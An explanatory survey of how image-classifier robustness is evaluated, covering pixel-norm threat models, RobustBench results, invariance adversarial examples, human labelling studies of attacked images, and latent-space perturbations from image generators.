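# Robustness evaluation beyond pixel perturbations: latent-space and concept-level threat models

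## What does it mean to call an image classifier robust?

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the species of a bird. Researchers call a classifier robust when it keeps returning the right label after the image has changed in a way that shouldn't matter. A classifier can be accurate on ordinary test images without being robust. In 2014 Christian Szegedy and others showed that deep neural networks could misclassify images that differed from correctly classified ones by amounts too faint for a person to notice. Such an image is called an adversarial example. Some people test for robustness because somebody could exploit this weakness, for instance by putting stickers on a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Others use the same tests only to learn how well a model handles ordinary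 variation.

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, gave a formal definition. It uses two functions. One, f, is the classifier under test. The other, o, is an oracle, an imagined judge that returns the answer informed people would give. That answer is the oracle label. Take a test image x′ and a changed version of it, x. The changed image is an adversarial example when the distance between the two is at most some small number ε and

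f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x).

From left to right, the line means that the classifier labels the original correctly, that the change does not alter the correct label, and that the classifier mislabels the changed image. Most testers do not check the middle equality. They reuse the original's label for the changed image, assuming that such a small change cannot have altered the correct label.

The condition on distance is an example of a threat model, which specifies what changes an attacker or tester may make to an input and how large those changes may be. The largest change allowed, here ε, is the threat model's budget. A claim that a classifier is robust is incomplete unless it names a threat model.

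### Measuring a change in pixels

Most threat models for images measure the size of a change with a norm, which turns a list of changes in pixel values into a single number. Three norms are common. To see how they differ, suppose an image has four grey pixels with brightness values 100, 150, 200 and 50, on a scale from 0 to 255, and an attacker changes them to 103, 150, 196 and 50. The differences are +3, 0, −4 and 0.

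- The L0 norm counts the pixels that changed. Here it is 2.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared differences: √(9 + 16) = 5.
- The L∞ norm is the largest single difference, whatever its sign. Here it is 4.

Papers usually rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1, so the same change has an L∞ size of 4/255 and an L2 size of 5/255, or about 0.02. The L0 size stays at 2.

Budgets in different norms allow quite different changes to an image. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. Its two usual budgets are 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2. An attacker who moves every number by 8/255 stays within the L∞ budget but produces a change of about 1.74 in L2, more than three times the L2 budget. The L2 budget lets an attacker move a single colour value by 127 brightness levels if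 the rest stay unchanged, which is about sixteen times what the L∞ budget permits.

Robustness in one norm need not carry over to another. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers hardened against pixel perturbations, lists a vision transformer called XCiT-S12 at 56.14% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) attacks an L∞-hardened XCiT-S12, among other models, under an L0 budget of 20 pixels, each of which may take any value. The strongest attack reduced the transformer's accuracy to 7.4% on 1,000 test images. A smaller network whose training included images with a limited number of altered pixels kept 31.9% accuracy at the same budget.

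### A bird, a generator and two more threat models

All three norms compare images pixel by pixel, which is a poor way to measure whether their content has changed. Two other threat models define perturbations by how an image is generated (latent-space) or by what it shows (concept-level).

A generator is a trained model that turns a vector of numbers, called the latent code, into an image. In one common design, the generative adversarial network, the generator is trained alongside a second network that is trained to distinguish its output from real images, until random codes produce plausible images. A latent shift is a continuous change δ that turns the code z into z + δ, and its budget ε is the maximum length of δ.

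A concept is a property of an image that people can name and check, such as "red wing". CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 11,788 bird photographs from 200 species, has annotations for 112 concepts. A concept edit switches one or more concepts on or off. Its natural budget is the Hamming distance, which is the number of concepts the edit changes.

Suppose a generator produces a photograph of a red-winged bird on a branch, and a classifier names the species correctly. A tester could change the picture in three ways.

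The tester could add faint noise that changes each pixel value by at most 8/255. The bird, its pose and the branch do not change, and hardly anyone would doubt which species it is.

The tester could instead change the latent code slightly and generate the picture again. The head might turn a little, the light might soften and the branch might slide to the left. Almost every pixel value could change by far more than 8/255, even though a person would see much the same photograph. Which of these changes happen depends on the generator, and nobody chose them individually.

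Or the tester could switch the wing from red to blue and try to leave everything else unchanged. This is a concept edit with a Hamming distance of 1, and unlike the faint noise, it can change the oracle label. If wing colour varies within the species, a robust classifier should keep its prediction. But if colour distinguishes this species from a neighbouring one, the oracle label changes and the classifier is right to change its prediction too. Someone therefore has to determine which case applies before counting a changed prediction as an error.

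Terms for these perturbations vary across the literature. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which compares ordinary classifiers with classifiers that work through concepts, calls latent shifts "geometric" perturbations and concept edits "semantic" ones.

"Latent space" has two uses. Here it means the input space of a generator, the set of all codes from which the generator can make an image. Other papers use the phrase, or a similar one, for the hidden layers of the classifier under test, meaning the numbers the classifier computes between image and label. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, a 2019 paper with an entry on RobustBench, uses "latent" in this second sense. Shifting a generator's latent code produces a new image, which a tester can show to any classifier and to people. A shift in a classifier's hidden layers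 applies only to that classifier, and there may be no image that would produce it.

### Three kinds of claim

Whatever the threat model, researchers make three rather different sorts of claim about it, and the single word "robust" often covers them all.

The weakest sense of robustness concerns average behaviour under random changes. A tester can draw a thousand random latent shifts within the budget, generate a version of the bird from each, and measure how often the predicted species changes, which is called the prediction flip rate. If the prediction never changes, the true rate for shifts drawn in the same way is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. This test suits someone concerned with ordinary variation, but it does not rule out a harmful shift somewhere within the budget. Zhang and colleagues state that results on sampled changes give no guarantee over a whole neighbourhood. *PRBench*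 (2025), a benchmark of robustness to random changes, includes ordinarily trained networks that mostly withstand random noise but score close to zero under deliberate attack.

A deliberate attack is a search for the worst change. The usual method for pixels starts from the gradient, which shows how the classifier's error would respond to a slight change in each pixel value. The attacker moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the error, brings the result back within the budget if it has gone outside, and repeats. The same idea works on a latent code, since the attacker can compute the gradient through the generator as well. If the attack succeeds and the oracle label has not changed, it proves that a harmful change exists for that image. A failed attack is much harder to interpret, because a better search might have succeeded.

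RobustBench's records show that a standard set of attacks can overestimate robustness. The leaderboard runs AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, on every model. The runner-up on its CIFAR-10 L∞ table keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an adaptive attack, designed for that particular defence, lowered the figure to 73.10%. For an older defence called k-Winners-Take-All, further attacks lowered accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. RobustBench therefore ranks models by best known robust accuracy, the lowest figure that any accepted attack has produced. To enter, a model must generally have non-zero gradients, behave deterministically, and not run an optimisation loop while it classifies, because defences that break these rules often only make gradient-based search harder.

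A proved guarantee is a mathematical argument that no change within the budget can alter a given classifier's prediction on a given image, so it does not depend on anyone's skill at searching for such a change. The largest budget for which the argument holds is the certified radius. Some proof methods rely on random sampling, so their guarantees hold only with a stated high probability.

For a given model and threat model, the true accuracy under the worst permitted change lies between the accuracy that has been proved and the accuracy measured under the best attack. This range is usually wide. One small network on the RobustBench table is an exception, with 32.24% proved and 32.64% under attack, so its true accuracy at that perturbation budget is known to within 0.4 percentage points. However, its accuracy on unchanged images is only 44.73%, which is a serious drawback.

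Proofs are also limited to the threat model they assume. Song and colleagues took a classifier of handwritten digits with a proof that, for 94.2% of samples, no change of up to 0.1 per pixel (on the 0-to-1 scale) could cause an error. They then searched a generator's latent space, with no pixel budget, for new digits that the classifier got wrong. Five paid workers labelled each image, and their majority vote served as the oracle label. In 88.8% of cases, this label matched the digit the generator was supposed to draw, which confirmed that the classifier was wrong. That figure is not directly comparable with the 5.8% of samples that the proof left open, because the search kept only images that already fooled the classifier. The proof still held because, as the researchers noted, they had switched to a different threat model.

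### Where the pixel benchmarks stand

Tests against pixel perturbations remain the most standardised part of the field. On 2 April 2026, the top network in RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 table came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of the 186 hardened models in RobustBench's catalogue, is the source for the leaders below on the L2 version of CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of everyday photographs.

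| Dataset and budget | Leader's accuracy, unchanged images | Leader's accuracy under attack | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench, 2 April 2026 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | RobustBench, 3 April 2026 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | Bunzel, July 2026 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel, July 2026 |

Bunzel ranks models by AutoAttack alone, so the scores in the last two rows are best read as upper limits that an adaptive attack might lower. Both leading models in those rows use MeanSparse, an add-on also used by the CIFAR-10 runner-up, whose score fell by about two points.

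An ordinarily trained network on the CIFAR-10 L∞ table has 94.78% accuracy on unchanged images and 0% under attack. The best-known early defence, from 2018, reaches 44.04% under attack. Accuracy under attack has risen a lot since then, but the current leader is a very wide network that used 300 million additional synthetic training images. Bunzel also finds that all the hardened models for that perturbation budget are, on average, 7.59 percentage points less accurate on unchanged images than ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design. On ImageNet the gap is 8.52 points.

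The top of the rankings has changed little recently. The newest model in the catalogue that Bunzel surveyed dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the same networks first on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This may reflect fewer submissions as much as a lack of progress.

Robust accuracy may also have a ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves that relate robustness to model size, data and computing power, and the curves level off at about 90% on CIFAR-10. They then ran a small study in which people labelled the attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too. People fell short because some of the attacks, while staying within the pixel budget, had changed the images so that they no longer matched their original labels.

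## Why is a small change in pixels a poor measure of changed content?

All the attacked CIFAR-10 images that people could no longer label correctly were within the standard pixel budget. This can happen because a norm combines changes in pixel values without regard to where they occur or what they depict. Two images of the same thing can therefore be further apart in pixels than two images of different things.

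### Distances that mislead in both directions

Slightly brightening a photograph of a goldfinch doesn't change which bird it shows, but it can change the pixels by a large amount. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, contains 150,528 numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, adding 0.05 to every number gives a change with an L2 size of 0.05 × √150,528, or about 19.4. Its L∞ size is 0.05, more than three times the 4/255 budget of the ImageNet benchmark.

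An extreme case is a picture of a fence with black and white stripes, each one pixel wide. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel flips every value between 0 and 1, which gives an L2 distance of about 388, the largest possible between two images of this size. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) puts the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs at about 130. By this measure, the two pictures of the fence differ about three times as much as two unrelated photographs.

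Small distances can also mislead. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in one ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an L2 size of 19, and the hermit crab in another with a strawberry, a change with an L2 size of 22. Beside each edited picture, they put a copy of the original with imperceptible random noise of the same L2 size.

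The paper gives neither the image size nor the pixel scale for these examples, so the comparison with the brightness shift of 19.4 is approximate. The scale must be close to 0-to-1, because on a 0-to-255 scale an L2 norm of 19 would allow a single colour value to change by only 19 brightness levels. The comparison with the noise holds on any scale, since the two changes have the same norm.

A small change in pixels can alter an object if the object covers little of the image. A change of size 19 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image moves each value by about 0.05. The same change can move each value by about 0.3 if it is confined to a patch of 37 by 37 pixels, which is less than 3% of the image. That is enough to repaint much of the patch. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the problem will arise in any dataset with small objects.

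A year earlier, the same five researchers published a similar pair of images in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019). A nearly invisible perturbation has an L2 norm of 24.3, while one that erases a tennis ball and leaves a strawberry has a norm of 23.2, so the norm ranks the two changes in the wrong order. The researchers concede that the example is ambiguous because the original photograph contained both objects.

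### Too sensitive, or not sensitive enough

A classifier can go wrong in two ways when an image changes. In the adversarial examples described so far, called sensitivity adversarial examples, the prediction changes although the content is the same. In an invariance adversarial example, the content belongs to another class after the change, but the prediction stays the same. Suppose the classifier f labels the original image x correctly, x* is a changed version within the budget, and o is the oracle. Then x* is an invariance adversarial example if f(x*) = f(x) but o(x*) ≠ o(x).

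Tramèr and colleagues also require that people can still assign x* to some class, which rules out an unrecognisable smear. Without the budget, any unrelated picture of a 3 that the classifier mistakes for an 8 would count as an attack on a picture of an 8.

Ordinary pixel tests reuse the original image's label, so they can find only sensitivity examples. When a classifier calls the pineapple a goldfinch, the test records a correct answer. Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate the danger with a classifier that returns the same label for every input. This classifier is useless, but it is perfectly robust in the usual sense because no perturbation can change its prediction. Its low accuracy on ordinary images would expose it, but a less extreme classifier with the same fault may be harder to spot.

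### Why no pixel budget fits

Tramèr and colleagues trace both faults to a mismatch between the norm and the oracle. They call a distance d aligned with the oracle if every image is nearer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. In symbols, whenever o(x) = o(x₁) ≠ o(x₂),

d(x, x₁) < d(x, x₂).

The goldfinch examples show that the L2 norm is not aligned. Let ε*(x) be the L2 size of the smallest change that turns x into a recognisable member of another class. Suppose that for the goldfinch photograph, the smallest such change produces the pineapple version, at a distance of 19. Brightening the whole original by 0.08 leaves the same bird in the picture, but at a distance of about 31.

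Training the classifier requires choosing a budget. With a budget of 10, the training does not cover the brightened picture, so the classifier may get it wrong. With a budget of 35, the training covers both the brightened picture and the pineapple, so a classifier that meets its target has to call the pineapple a goldfinch. A budget of 25 has both problems, because the training covers the pineapple but not the brightened picture.

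Only the second half of this dilemma necessarily holds. A small budget allows errors on the brightened picture but does not cause them, and another kind of training might remove them. A classifier that always agreed with the oracle would make neither kind of error, but it would score badly on a pixel test with a budget of 35 because it would correctly change its answer for the pineapple. So the conflict is between large pixel budgets and correct labels, and the argument does not rule out a single classifier that is both stable and sensitive where it should be.

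The threshold ε*(x) also varies from image to image. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than other pairs, which makes it hard to set one budget for a whole dataset.

#### How hard is it to find a better distance?

Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing an aligned distance to replace the norm is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with the oracle.

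An aligned distance can be turned into a perfect classifier, which stores one labelled picture per class and gives each new image the label of the picture nearest to it under that distance. By definition, the picture from the image's own class is nearer than all the others, so the label is always right. Conversely, a perfect classifier can be turned into an aligned distance, which is 0 between two images if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't.

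The lemma also holds approximately, so a distance that was nearly aligned would still give a fairly good classifier. Suppose a distance gets 1% of the comparisons wrong for any pair of classes. With ten classes, labelling an image involves nine comparisons that could go wrong, so the method would mislabel at most about 9% of images.

But alignment is a stronger requirement than robustness tests need. An aligned distance must put every goldfinch photograph nearer to this one than any photograph of anything else. A tester needs only a set of changes to this photograph that preserve its label, and can often describe such a set without solving the classification problem, for instance by allowing slight rotations or brightening. The lemma rules out an easy universal measure of content, but not measures that do better than pixel norms for a limited purpose.

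In practice, a distance built from an existing classifier would also inherit that classifier's mistakes, so it would be wrong for exactly the images that a robustness test is supposed to find.

### An experiment with handwritten digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested their argument on MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. They chose it because they considered it the only image dataset on which anyone had achieved strong robustness to pixel perturbations. They used L∞ budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, roughly ten and thirteen times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker could turn every digit into the same grey square.

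Their program looked for small changes that would turn one digit into another. To alter an 8, for example, it rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images of other digits, then picked a transformed image close to the 8. For the L∞ budgets, it blended the 8 towards that image as far as the budget allowed. For L0, it grouped the differing pixels into clusters and tried changing only some of them, to leave out changes that didn't affect the digit's identity. The program did not use any of the classifiers under test. It produced 100 images for L0 and 100 for each L∞ budget, and one of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

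Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a digit other than the original. All the raters gave the same label to 98 out of 100 unaltered digits.

The automated L∞ alterations succeeded in 21% of cases at a budget of 0.3 and in 37% at 0.4, while the handmade ones succeeded in 26% and 88%. The difference at 0.4 suggests that the automated rate was lower mostly because of the program's limitations, since a person with an editor could change most digits within the same budget. The L0 alterations changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average and succeeded in 55% of cases.

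The researchers then gave the successful automatically generated images to several classifiers and checked how often each agreed with the new human label. Binary-ABS, listed in the table, is a defence with high measured robustness on MNIST.

| Alteration | Ordinary network | Binary-ABS | Network hardened for L∞ 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 80% | 47% | 56% |
| L∞ 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| L∞ 0.4 | 51% | 8% | 16% |

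All the hardened classifiers agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did. In the last column, only the L∞ 0.3 figure falls within the threat model that its network was hardened against.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the middle row is based on about 21 images and the result depends partly on which ordinary network is the baseline. In the 2019 version of the study, the ordinary network also scored 0% on the successful L∞ images, and its 54% on the L0 images was below the 58% of one hardened model. A better-controlled test by Tramèr and colleagues gives firmer support to the claim that hardening makes matters worse. They trained a series of networks of the same design against L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4, and found that agreement with people on the altered digits fell as the training budget rose. Even networks hardened against changes below 0.1 did worse than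 an undefended one.

#### A certificate for the wrong label

The tests included a classifier that Huan Zhang and others had published in 2019 with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of the test digits, no L∞ change of up to 0.4 can alter its correct prediction. On the 100 automated images at that budget, the classifier returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%, according to the paper's results section (the introduction gives 60%). On the handmade images, it agreed with people on 12%, about the rate expected from guessing.

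The guarantee still holds. The low scores are mainly due to the budget and have little to do with this classifier. A classifier that hardly ever changes its answer will agree with people about as often as people keep the original label. People changed their label for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones, so they kept it for 63% and 12%. Any other classifier with an equally strong guarantee would have scored about the same.

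A classifier can ignore such large changes and still do well on ordinary test digits. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to features that predict the label in the dataset but do not define it. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, even after L∞ changes of 0.4, though people don't use it to recognise an 8.

A simplified version of their mathematical example has two features. Let z be −1 or +1 with equal probability. The first feature is x₁ = z/2, and its sign is the oracle label. The second feature, x₂, almost always equals z, but only because of how the data was selected. A classifier that reads only the sign of x₂ is therefore almost always right. It also withstands any L∞ change of up to 0.99, because x₂ is 1 away from zero. But x₁ is only 0.5 away from zero, so a change slightly larger than 0.5 can reverse the oracle label. The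 classifier has nearly perfect robust accuracy at a budget of 0.99, yet an attacker with the same budget can make it disagree with the oracle on every input by changing x₁.

Varying the misleading features during training should help, and on MNIST it partly did. When networks were also trained on slightly rotated and shifted digits, their labels matched people's more often. Even with these digits, networks trained against large pixel budgets still did worse than the undefended network.

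### What people see in attacked photographs

Digits on a plain background are easy to redraw, so the MNIST results may not carry over to photographs. For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues relied on examples from earlier work. An L∞ change of 16/255 can make a picture of a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class, and changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people about CIFAR-10 images. Both sizes are well above the benchmark budgets.

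Pixel perturbations can affect people as well as networks. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) crafted perturbations against ten networks at once and showed the resulting images to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each. The perturbations influenced which of two classes people chose. However, the researchers deliberately chose a perturbation size (32/255) at which people with unlimited time would still see the original class, so the result concerns hurried perception and the oracle label did not change.

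#### Perturbations that change the category

Gaziv and colleagues took photographs from nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab, and used neural networks to guide the search for a perturbation that would move each picture out of its category. Some of the networks had ordinary training and others were hardened. They then showed each picture for 200 milliseconds to people recruited online, 119 in total, who had to choose one of the nine categories.

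When image changes had an L2 budget of 30 and were guided by a network hardened at a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. Changes guided by the ordinary network had almost no effect on people at the same budget, and the researchers estimate that random noise of that size also leaves recognition intact. All three kinds of change can have the same norm, so the norm alone cannot determine whether people see something else.

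The perturbations steered people toward specific categories as well as degrading the images. When the researchers targeted a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in another photograph from the target category, within the same perturbation budget, did not have this effect. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so haste does not explain the results.

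A budget of 30 is well below the typical distance of 130 between two photographs, but it is large for a robustness test. The ImageNet benchmark's L∞ budget of 4/255 allows an L2 change of at most about 6.1 in an image of this size. Even with the most efficient guide, the budget had to reach about 9 before people chose the intended category more than 10% of the time. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that perturbations within the ImageNet benchmark's budget often change labels.

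#### Invalid images in a standard benchmark

The small study behind the estimated human ceiling near 90% gives more direct evidence for CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network at the usual budget of 8/255. Three people labelled each attacked image and rated their confidence as high or low, and GPT-4 served as a fourth rater. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or about 28%, were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label, typically because the attack had added recognisable features of another animal.

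The human ceiling of 90.46% assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, which nobody checked. All three raters belonged to the research team. The attack targeted the network and not the raters, so the figure does not measure how well people would withstand an attack on their own vision.

The attack explains only part of the shortfall, because some of these small photographs were evidently hard to recognise even before it. The ceiling implies that people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly. The researchers report that this was 25% lower than on the clean originals, so accuracy on the originals was about 85% if the 25% is a proportion, or 89% if it is a difference in percentage points.

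Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the benchmark. This raises their network's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. A permanent list of exclusions might not suit other networks, though, because attacks on them would make different images invalid.

#### Robust classifiers and human categories

Even a valid pixel test may reveal little about whether a classifier sorts images into categories as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) studied this with four hardened ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. Without setting a pixel budget, they searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that two of the classifiers would confidently place in different categories, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then each chose between the two categories for a share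 of the 1,008 pictures, with ten people judging each picture.

Each of the four classifiers was tested on pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier, and it matched an individual person's choice between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority vote of the other people who saw the same picture matched that choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. So people mostly agreed about what the pictures showed, while the classifiers seemed to do no better than a coin toss.

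The four classifiers had to average 50% because each comparison used two classifiers that gave opposite answers, so the person always agreed with exactly one of them. The individual scores are still informative, because a classifier with human-like categories could have scored far above 50% at the others' expense, and none of the four did.

Reznik and colleagues avoided this difficulty in a further comparison by testing 17 more hardened classifiers that had played no part in making the pictures. These matched individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. Among the 17, the classifiers that were more robust to pixel attacks did not match people significantly better. The researchers stress that this is not a failure of pixel robustness itself, because the classifiers came with no guarantee about pictures so far from their test images.

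### The case for pixel tests

Pixel tests remain in use despite these criticisms partly because they are easy to run. A tester needs a classifier, some labelled images and a limit on the size of the perturbation, but no image generator, which would introduce its own faults. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) applied one attack to 283 networks, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs on each. Each network took between half an hour and four hours on eight graphics processors. By contrast, Tramèr and colleagues' program took minutes for each digit, and they then needed forty people to say what the resulting images showed.

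Linsley and colleagues found that the more accurate a network was on ImageNet, the larger the pixel changes needed to fool it (rank correlation 0.70). They used the same attack on every network, which makes the results comparable, but it took only three gradient steps per attempt, so a longer search might have found smaller changes. They also compared the attacks with maps of the image regions that people find useful for recognising each object. Successful attacks on more accurate networks matched these maps less well (correlation −0.53). The larger changes were therefore easier to see but no more relevant to the content.

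Pixel tests still find real faults. The perturbations that Gaziv and colleagues derived from an ordinary network hardly affected people, so when one fools the network, the network has made a real error. Even for Bartoldson and colleagues' much stronger network, 1,902 of the 2,629 failures were on images that passed the validity check. With the invalid images removed, the network still trailed estimated human performance by 17 percentage points. Despite their criticism, Jacobsen and colleagues call developing classifiers robust to norm-bounded pixel perturbations "a useful benchmark task".

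Pixel tests become less trustworthy as classifiers become more robust. An ordinary network misclassifies images altered by faint patterns that mean nothing to people. An attack on a robust network more often has to add features of another class, and people may then label the image differently too, so someone has to inspect the failures before counting them, as Bartoldson and colleagues did.

A smaller budget would allow fewer invalid images, but the test would also cover a narrower range of harmless changes. The 4/255 budget for ImageNet already excludes the slightly brighter goldfinch photograph, so a classifier could pass at that budget and still misclassify it.

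## What does a shift in a generator's latent space do to an image?

A latent shift adds a vector δ, of length at most ε, to the code z from which a generator g makes an image. A classifier f is robust to these shifts at z if f(g(z + δ)) is the correct label for every allowed δ.

This definition does not limit how far the pixels may move. *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (2021) describes the results of both pixel and latent attacks as visually indistinguishable from the original. A latent budget does not ensure this, though a small pixel budget usually does. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* that the image after a latent shift can be far from the original in pixels.

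Papers also differ in how they measure the step. Many cap the change to each number in the code instead of the step's overall length. With a code of ten numbers, a cap of 0.3 on each change allows a step of length up to about 0.95.

### Starting from a real photograph

To test a real photograph x, a tester first needs a code z for which g(z) looks like x. Some generators come with an encoder, a network that outputs such a code. For others, the tester has to search for one. The match is rarely exact, so the total change has two parts:

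g(z + δ) − x = [g(z) − x] + [g(z + δ) − g(z)].

The left bracket is the reconstruction error, which is there before any shift. The right bracket is the effect of the shift itself.

In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) trained a generator called StyleGAN on 69,480 photographs from ten broad ImageNet classes, then searched for the code that best reproduced each photograph. An ordinary classifier trained on the reconstructions correctly classified 74.72% of the reconstructed test pictures, but only 67.21% of the original test photographs. The reconstruction error evidently includes differences that affect a classifier.

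A tester who compares the prediction for g(z + δ) with the prediction for x will blame the shift for some errors caused by encoding x as z. The fair baseline is the prediction for g(z). Starting from random codes avoids the problem, but the results then apply to generated images, which a classifier may handle differently from photographs.

### Equal steps, unequal changes

Two latent shifts of the same length can change a picture by very different amounts. For small steps, calculus gives the size of the change. The generator's Jacobian J is a table with one row per pixel value and one column per number in the code, and each entry is the rate at which that pixel value changes with that number. The change in the picture is then approximately Jδ, and its squared L2 size is approximately

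‖g(z + δ) − g(z)‖² ≈ δᵀJᵀJδ.

Suppose a generator turns two numbers into two pixel values, with J = diag(10, 0.1). The first number affects only the first pixel, at a rate of 10, and the second number affects only the second pixel, at a rate of 0.1. A step δ = (0.3, 0) changes the image by 3. A step δ = (0, 0.3) has the same length but changes the image by 0.03, a hundred times less. The codes at distance 0.3 from z form a circle, which the generator maps to a very thin ellipse.

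The same ε can also change an image by different amounts in different generators. If h(z) = g(z/2), then h can make exactly the same pictures as g, but a step of 0.3 in its code does only what a step of 0.15 does in g. A classifier would look more robust at the same ε under h only because h rescales the code. Testers can correct for this by stating ε relative to the spread of the codes, if both generators draw their codes from the same kind of distribution. Even then, equal steps in different directions within one generator can change the image by different amounts, and a step in a generator of faces is not equivalent to a step in a generator of birds.

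Xiao and colleagues capped latent changes at 1 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10, and followed Lin and colleagues in using 0.02 for ImageNet. They chose these values based on the quality of the resulting images. The MNIST cap is fifty times the ImageNet cap, but this does not mean the MNIST test was fifty times as demanding.

A tester could report the size of Jδ instead of the size of δ, but that is a pixel distance and has the same faults as any other. So neither ε nor the size of the resulting pixel change measures how much the image's content changes.

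### Do ordinary attacks produce realistic images?

Most combinations of pixel values look like static. Researchers often picture realistic images as a thin, curved surface, called a manifold, within the space of all possible images. A change is on-manifold if the result is still on this surface and off-manifold otherwise. Nobody knows the surface for photographs, so in practice "on-manifold" usually means that some generator can produce the image.

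Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset whose surface they knew. It consists of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, which a program shifts, shears, scales and rotates at random. The program is a perfect generator, and its latent code contains the settings of these transformations. For each successful pixel attack, the researchers searched the permitted transformations of the same letter in the same font for the image nearest to the attacked one. The nearest image was almost always the unattacked original, which means the attacks had moved off the surface almost at right angles to it.

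Random noise would give nearly the same result. The images have 784 pixels and the transformations have only six degrees of freedom, so a small change in a random direction would have, on average, less than 1% of its squared length along the surface. The result therefore shows that pixel attacks make little use of natural variation, but not that they specifically avoid it.

Stutz and colleagues then attacked the latent code, changing each number in it by at most 0.3. For the letters, they changed only the transformation settings. For handwritten characters, clothing and faces, where the surface is unknown, they trained a separate generator for each class, so that any code given to the generator of eights should produce an eight.

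They found misclassified pictures on all four datasets, although these were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. The changes looked meaningful, such as a rotated letter, an 8 without its tail, or a pullover without its collar. Most of the face pictures were not very realistic because the generators were not good enough.

#### Is this just ordinary test error?

Stutz and colleagues argue that robustness on the manifold is essentially generalisation, meaning accuracy on new images from the same source. An on-manifold adversarial example could turn up in ordinary data, so misclassifying it is an ordinary error. To test this, they trained networks of the same design on between 250 and 40,000 images. More training data lowered both test error and the success rate of latent attacks, but hardly changed the success rate of pixel attacks. The link between test error and the success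 rate of latent attacks was close for the letters and handwritten characters and looser for clothing.

The argument omits the difference between average and worst-case error. Even if a classifier misclassifies very few typical images, almost every image could still have a misclassified image close to it.

A theorem about Gaussian distributions, which *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) uses for a related purpose, shows how a classifier's error rate limits its robustness to latent shifts. Suppose a generator draws its codes from a standard Gaussian and a classifier mislabels the images generated from 1% of them. Then at least half of all codes lie within a distance of 2.33 of a code whose image is mislabeled, while two random codes of 100 numbers are typically about 14 apart. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% raises the limit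 only to 3.09. Low test error is therefore necessary for a classifier to withstand large latent shifts, but it is not sufficient, because the errors may be scattered so that most codes are much closer to one than the theorem requires.

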